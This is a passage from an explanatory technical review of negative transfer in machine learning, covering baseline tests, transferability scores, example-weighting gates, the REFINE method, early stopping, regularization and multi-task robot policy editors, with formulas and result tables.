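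Corrected pretraining greatly reduced the need for computationally demanding r²SCAN data. With 1,000 r²SCAN structures, it outperformed training from scratch on more than 10,000. But its advantage shrank as the dataset grew, because each doubling of the r²SCAN data reduced the energy error by about 35% when training from scratch and only 19% after pretraining. If both trends continued, training from scratch would catch up at about 720,000 structures for energies and 317,000 for forces. Both figures exceed the dataset's size, so nobody knows whether pretraining would then become harmful or merely stop helping.

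When there are very few r²SCAN results, it may be better not to retrain the whole network. *Efficient Cross-Functional Learning for Atomistic Modeling of Materials* compares fine-tuning on several functionals at once with delta-learning, which learns only the difference between a fast functional and a more accurate one. Delta-learning worked best when data and computing power were limited, and was competitive with up to 100 times less computation. The early layers of the pretrained network transferred best between functionals, as they did between photographs and medical scans.

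## Methods for detecting a harmful proxy and limiting the damage

Researchers found most of the harm described so far by training a second model without the proxy and comparing the two. Engineers can run the same test if they have enough target data for the comparison. Other methods try to predict harm from the pretrained model alone, or limit a bad proxy's effect on the result.

### Testing against the baseline

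Suppose a hospital sets aside n labelled scans, trains one model with the proxy and one without it on the remaining scans, and runs both on the n scans. Scans that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help to decide which is better. Let q be the share of scans on which exactly one model is right, and d the true difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about

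n = 7.85 × (q − d²) / d²

scans. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

| Scans on which exactly one model is right | Needed to detect 2 points | Needed to detect 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 970 | 150 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 620 |
| 30% | 5,900 | 930 |

If q is 10%, detecting a two-point difference takes about 2,000 held-out scans. A hospital with 50,000 labelled scans can hold out that many, but it needs a proxy least. A hospital with 500 might hold out 100, which would reliably reveal only differences of about 8.5 points or more. With cross-validation, the smaller hospital splits its scans into five parts and trains five pairs of models, testing each pair on the part left out of its training. This uses all 500 scans for testing and lowers the detectable difference to about four points. But each model trains on only 400 scans, and the result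 for a borderline proxy could change at 500, as it did when the blood-marker study added patients.

Severe harm takes far fewer scans to detect. Even if q were 30%, about 85 scans would be enough to detect a 16-point loss of accuracy, which is as large as the loss of AUC in the chest X-ray model preconditioned with photographs.

The hospital also doesn't need a significant result to choose a model. It can keep whichever one gets more of the held-out scans right. With 100 scans, q = 10% and a true difference of two points, it would pick the worse model about a quarter of the time, for an average loss of half a point. A small test set is therefore a good safeguard against a very harmful proxy but a poor way to prove slight harm. It also doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the hospital retrained both models. Under differential privacy, both training runs and the comparison use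 some of the privacy budget.

### Transferability scores

A transferability score rates a pretrained network for a target task without fine-tuning it. Two common ones are LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) and LogME (logarithm of maximum evidence).

LEEP uses the network's original classes, however irrelevant they are. Let θ_z(x) be the probability that the network assigns to source class z for target image x. Let P(y | z) be the share of target images with label y when each image counts in proportion to its θ_z(x). For n labelled target images,

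LEEP = (1/n) × sum over images i of log [ sum over classes z of P(yᵢ | z) × θ_z(xᵢ) ].

Suppose a network trained on cats and dogs is given four X-rays. It assigns the two pneumonia scans an 80% chance of being a cat and the two healthy scans a 20% chance. Then P(pneumonia | cat) is 0.8 and P(pneumonia | dog) is 0.2. The probability of the correct diagnosis is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for every scan, pneumonia or healthy. LEEP is the average log of this probability, so it is log 0.68 ≈ −0.39. A network that assigned every scan the same probabilities would score log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

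LogME works on the frozen network's features instead. It assumes that each label is a weighted sum of the features plus normally distributed noise, and that the weights also come from a normal distribution. It averages the probability of the actual labels over all possible weights, then divides the logarithm of that average by the number of examples. It chooses the variances of the weights and the noise to maximise this score. Averaging over the weights penalises features that fit the labels only at a few precise weight settings.

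Neither formula has a term for a network trained from scratch, so the scores can rank sources but can't detect harm. For example, a LEEP of −0.39 is better than −0.69, but it doesn't show whether the cat-and-dog network will beat the baseline after fine-tuning. Gradient subspace distance has the same limitation. The linear probe that Choshen and colleagues used for language models does have a reference point, because it subtracts the plain model's accuracy.

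Even the ranking these scores give can be poor. In *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the scores of checkpoints, copies of a network saved during a single ImageNet training run, with their accuracy after fine-tuning. LogME was good at picking the best checkpoint for classifying aircraft models and flowers, and somewhat worse for CIFAR-10. LEEP and a related score, NCE, hardly tracked the fine-tuned accuracy, especially on flowers. The test is demanding, since neighbouring checkpoints differ less than separate source datasets do, and it covers only three target datasets.

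### Giving suspect source examples less weight

The gate that Wang and colleagues proposed works on single examples, whereas DP-MixMin weights whole sources and Jain and colleagues removed whole ImageNet classes. The gate rests on an identity from statistics. If P_T(x, y) and P_S(x, y) are the probabilities of drawing image x with label y from the target and the source, then the average loss on the target equals the average over the source of

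[P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y)] × loss.

These probabilities are unknown, so Wang and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a network trained to tell target examples from source examples. If D is the probability it assigns to an example being from the target, the best possible discriminator has D = P_T / (P_T + P_S), so the ratio is D / (1 − D). A source example with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with D = 0.5 gets a weight of 1. The discriminator receives the label as well as the image's features, so it can give a low weight to an ordinary image with the wrong label.

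On the damaged Amazon-to-SLR task, the ungated network levelled off near 70% accuracy. With the gate, it reached 81.3% when 30% of the target training images had labels and 90.2% when half did, just above the baselines of 79.1% and 89.4%. With no target labels, the gate added only 0.2 points, because the discriminator then has no examples of correct target pairs. Six deep transfer methods were also tested on eight tasks each, with 70% damage and few target labels. Without the gate, the source data reduced accuracy in 35 of the 48 cases. With the gate, it did so in four, by at most 0.8 points.

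The gate barely affects accuracy when the source is good. With undamaged webcam pictures as the source and SLR pictures as the target, it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It lost much more accuracy when the source was partly damaged. Wang and colleagues compared it with an oracle that removes exactly the damaged source images. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the Amazon-to-SLR task.

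| Chance of each kind of damage | Target images with labels | No source | No gate | Gate | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 30% | 79.5 | 70.4 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| 70% | 10% | 50.7 | 49.4 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 80.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 | 89.1 |
| 30% | 10% | 50.1 | 54.3 | 60.7 | 85.4 |

In the last row, about half the source images had neither kind of damage. The gate improved on the baseline by 10.6 points and the oracle by 35.3, so the gate missed most of the available benefit. The discriminator probably had too few target labels to separate good pairs from bad ones well.

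The gate also needs the source examples themselves. A hospital that downloads pretrained weights may not have them. (Synthetic probes avoid the problem in preconditioning, since they need no source dataset.)

### Adding a new network to frozen features

Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, propose a method, REFINE, that needs only the pretrained network. It freezes the network, trains a second and usually much smaller network on the raw target inputs, and puts a classifier on top of both sets of features. In the version they analyse, the prediction for input x is

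g(x) = u × h(x) + v · f(x),

where f(x) is the list of frozen features, h is the new network, and training chooses h, the number u and the weights v. If u = 0, this is a linear probe on the frozen features. If v = 0, it is a network trained from scratch. The best REFINE model is therefore at least as good as the best model of either kind, just as a regression that can pull its weights towards both zero and the pretrained weights includes ridge regression.

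Training has to find that model from n examples, and the extra parameters make this harder. Let p be the number of frozen features, d the number of inputs and β the smoothness of the true function. Let r measure the size and roughness of what remains after the best linear probe. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with the size of h suited to r, the expected excess error is at most

r^(2d/(2β+d)) × n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n.

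If d = 3 and β = 1.5, this is r/√n + p/n. With n = 10,000 examples and p = 10 frozen features, it is 0.002 for good features (r = 0.1) and 0.011 for useless ones (r = 1), compared with about 0.01 for training from scratch.

Up to logarithmic factors, REFINE's worst-case error over a class of target functions provably shrinks at least as fast as that of scratch training or the linear probe. The proof assumes a regression problem with a smooth true function, normally distributed noise and a training procedure that finds the best fit to the data. The guarantee still allows REFINE to do worse by a constant factor, so the useless features in the example can cause slight harm.

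The guarantee is also uninformative at the sample sizes in the experiments. The frozen convolutional network had 2,560 features and the target sets had at most 4,000 images, so the ratio of features to images, p/n, was at least 0.64, while in the theory predicting zero everywhere already has an error of at most 1.

The experiments are better evidence. The table gives accuracy in per cent on all seven tests with naturally different datasets.

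| Source → target | From scratch | Linear probe | REFINE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 56.6 | 38.9 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 photographs | 48.7 | 50.3 | 53.4 |
| Clip art → sketches | 18.9 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| USPS digits → MNIST digits | 62.1 | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| Book reviews → kitchen reviews | 71.7 | 66.7 | 72.7 |
| DVD reviews → electronics reviews | 68.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |

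REFINE did better than training from scratch on six of the seven, though several of the gains are no larger than the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 it did worse by 2.2 points, with a spread of about 0.4. This is negative transfer, contrary to the paper's title. The REFINE model could have matched the scratch network by ignoring the frozen features, but it evidently did not learn to do so in 30 epochs of ordinary training.

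REFINE was most useful when the source data was nearly worthless. Xu and colleagues pretrained a network on CIFAR-10 images after randomly changing 80% of the labels. A linear probe on the network's features reached 19.5% accuracy, while REFINE matched training from scratch at 56.6%. On four small tabular datasets, also with 80% of the source labels changed, REFINE was less accurate than the baseline in six of eight comparisons, by up to 1.8 percentage points.

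The gate did badly in these experiments, with 43.2% on CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 and 20.8% with the randomised labels, so its success on office photographs may not carry over to other tasks or implementations.

Protection also reduced the benefit of the pretrained network in a test that Xu and colleagues label "domain mismatch". REFINE reached 44.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.4% for a transformer trained from scratch and 47.7% for LoRA, which adapts the pretrained network itself. None of the comparisons includes fine-tuning every layer, the usual way to use a pretrained network.

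A second network can also supply information that the proxy data lacked. scGPT learned from the gene activity of separate cells, without their positions in the tissue. With 1,000 labelled lymph-node cells, methods that only adapted scGPT's features scored 0.24 to 0.29 on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A network trained from scratch with the positions scored 0.47, and REFINE scored about 0.52.

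### Stopping source training early

The remaining methods change the source model before it is used on the target task. Engineers usually choose the version with the highest accuracy on the source task. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence for this choice, which is that network designs with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to do better on later tasks, but the pattern does not hold across checkpoints of a single network.

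Gutstein, Lance and Shakkottai (2021), in *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?*, trained networks on 65 classes of CIFAR-100 and saved a copy every ten epochs. They replaced the last layer of each copy and fine-tuned it on 35 other classes, with ten images per class. Earlier copies did better on the new classes than the copy with the best accuracy on the original 65.

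Gutstein and colleagues also ran the experiment with the same classes as source and target, which removes any mismatch between the tasks. The fully trained network relearned its own task less accurately than a network with no pretraining. They attribute this to a general loss of the ability to learn. Some negative transfer may therefore come from training the source model for too long, which a better-matched dataset would not fix. The effect shrank with 50 and 250 target images per class, and it was slight when the source dataset was small.

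Deng and colleagues found a drawback to stopping early. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs for 200 epochs and transferred it to MNIST digits.

| Source epochs | Source accuracy | MNIST, frozen features | MNIST, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 70.2% | 96.5% | 99.30% |
| 200 | 95.3% | 88.5% | 99.46% |

The early checkpoint was 8 points better with frozen features but slightly worse after fine-tuning. In nine larger tests with ImageNet networks, the best frozen features also came from the middle of training, while later checkpoints generally did better after fine-tuning.

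To explain the difference, Deng and colleagues separated the strongest directions in the features, which held 80% of the total strength, from the rest. Between epochs 5 and 200, the accuracy of a classifier on the strongest directions fell from 88.2% to 58.7%, presumably because those directions had become specific to photographs. Accuracy on the weaker directions rose from 55.5% to 71.3%. Fine-tuning could repair the strong directions and still use the improved weak ones. With self-supervised pretraining there was no such peak, and frozen features kept improving.

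Early checkpoints also helped fine-tuning in Gutstein and colleagues' experiments, probably in part because they had only ten images per class. An engineer who fine-tunes on plenty of data therefore has little reason to stop pretraining early. An engineer with very few examples or a frozen network may benefit from stopping early, but has to test several checkpoints on data that are already scarce.

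### Regularizing the source model

Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, worked out how strongly to regularize a source model when the aim is transfer. The setting is the linear regression that pulls the target weights towards the pretrained ones. Let w₀ be the source task's true weights, w₁ the target's, and

a = (w₀ · w₁) / |w₀|²

their alignment. If the engineer scales the source weights by a factor s, the squared distance from sw₀ to w₁, minus the squared distance from zero to w₁, is

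|w₀|² × (s² − 2as).

Pretraining helps when s² − 2as is negative, so any s between 0 and 2a helps, and s = a is best. The same rule applied to the weight on the registry average in the blood-marker problem. With a = 0.3, the unscaled source weights (s = 1) do harm, since 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while scaling them by 0.3 gives 0.09 − 0.18 = −0.09, a small gain.

A ridge penalty on the source model shrinks the pretrained weights. Hedges proves that the best penalty for transfer is always stronger than the best penalty for the source task when a is between 0 and 1, and always weaker when a is above 1. In simulations with 500 weights, 250 source examples and 50 target examples, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the source-optimal one at a = 0.8, and 0.7 times at a = 1.2. An infinitely strong penalty reduces the pretrained weights to zero and restores the no-transfer baseline, so in this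 theory transfer with a perfectly chosen penalty is never worse than no transfer.

The right amount of shrinkage depends on a, the alignment between source and target, so it can't be chosen without knowing the target task. A company that trains one model for thousands of users cannot choose an amount that suits them all, because shrinkage that protects users whose tasks align badly with the source reduces the benefit to users whose tasks align well. In CIFAR-10 tests with blurred and noisy source images and clean target images, Hedges found that transfer also worked best with stronger regularization than the source task did. The tests compared source models only with one another, so they measured how much benefit was lost, not whether transfer did harm.

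### Training on more source tasks

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, tested how the number of source tasks affects transfer in simulated robots. They froze a base policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They then used trial and error on 2, 16 or 112 source tasks to train an "editor", a small network that changes the base policy's movements before the robot carries them out. The target was 18 other tasks that the base policy had been trained on but the editors had not. The base policy alone, which is the no-transfer baseline, succeeded in 23.0% to 23.8% of attempts.

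One kind of editor produced the whole movement, with a penalty for departing from the base policy's proposal. A second added a correction to the proposal under the same penalty, and a third added a correction with a fixed maximum size and no penalty. The table gives the success rate on the 18 target tasks, with the change from the baseline in brackets.

| Editor | 2 source tasks | 16 source tasks | 112 source tasks |
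| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole movement, penalty | 5.4% (−17.6) | 40.3% (+16.4) | 57.6% (+34.2) |
| Correction, penalty | 19.7% (−3.5) | 45.1% (+21.2) | 53.7% (+30.3) |
| Correction, maximum size | 1.0% (−22.3) | 23.1% (−0.7) | 50.0% (+26.7) |

With two source tasks, the whole-movement editor succeeded in 5.44% of attempts, compared with 23.00% for the base policy. All three editors trained on two tasks did worse than the base policy, even though they had success rates of 87% to 93.5% on those two tasks, so source performance did not predict transfer. With 16 source tasks, both editors with a penalty did better than the base policy, and with 112, all three did.

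The direct test needs far more data to detect small losses. Each result in the comparison rests on 1,800 pairs of attempts, which was enough to establish the loss of 3.5 points (95% interval from −5.9 to −1.1) but not the loss of 0.7 points. By the formula above, detecting a loss of 0.7 points would take nearly 50,000 pairs.

A broader set of tasks probably helps by covering more of the situations the robot meets later. For the editor with a maximum correction, moving from 2 to 112 tasks halved the visual distance between a new scene and the nearest training scene. The two-task editors had 2.5 times as many updates, so unequal training cannot explain the improvement from 2 to 16 tasks. However, each result in the table comes from one training run, and in shorter runs a second 112-task editor with a maximum correction scored 12 points below the first.

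The editors' gains are smaller against a stronger baseline. The base policy normally carries out eight actions from each plan, but Huang and colleagues limited it to five to match the editors. With eight, it succeeded in about 41% of attempts. Compared with that result, the 112-task editors score 7 to 17 percentage points higher, and the 16-task editors range from about 18 points lower to 4 points higher.

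The researchers could also make an editor more cautious after training by applying only part of its change. At half strength, the success rates of the 112-task editors rose by 3 to 9 points, and the share of attempts in which the editor turned a base-policy success into a failure fell from 5–12% to 4–6%. At quarter strength, this share fell no further, and the editors with a penalty did worse than at full strength.

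Limiting an editor's changes did not make up for training it on too few source tasks. In a second simulator, an editor trained on four tasks raised success on those tasks from 74.6% to 84.1% but lowered it on 12 others from 71.0% to 25.2%. Halving its changes reduced the share of spoiled attempts only from 48.3% to 40.5%, and the robot still did better without the editor.
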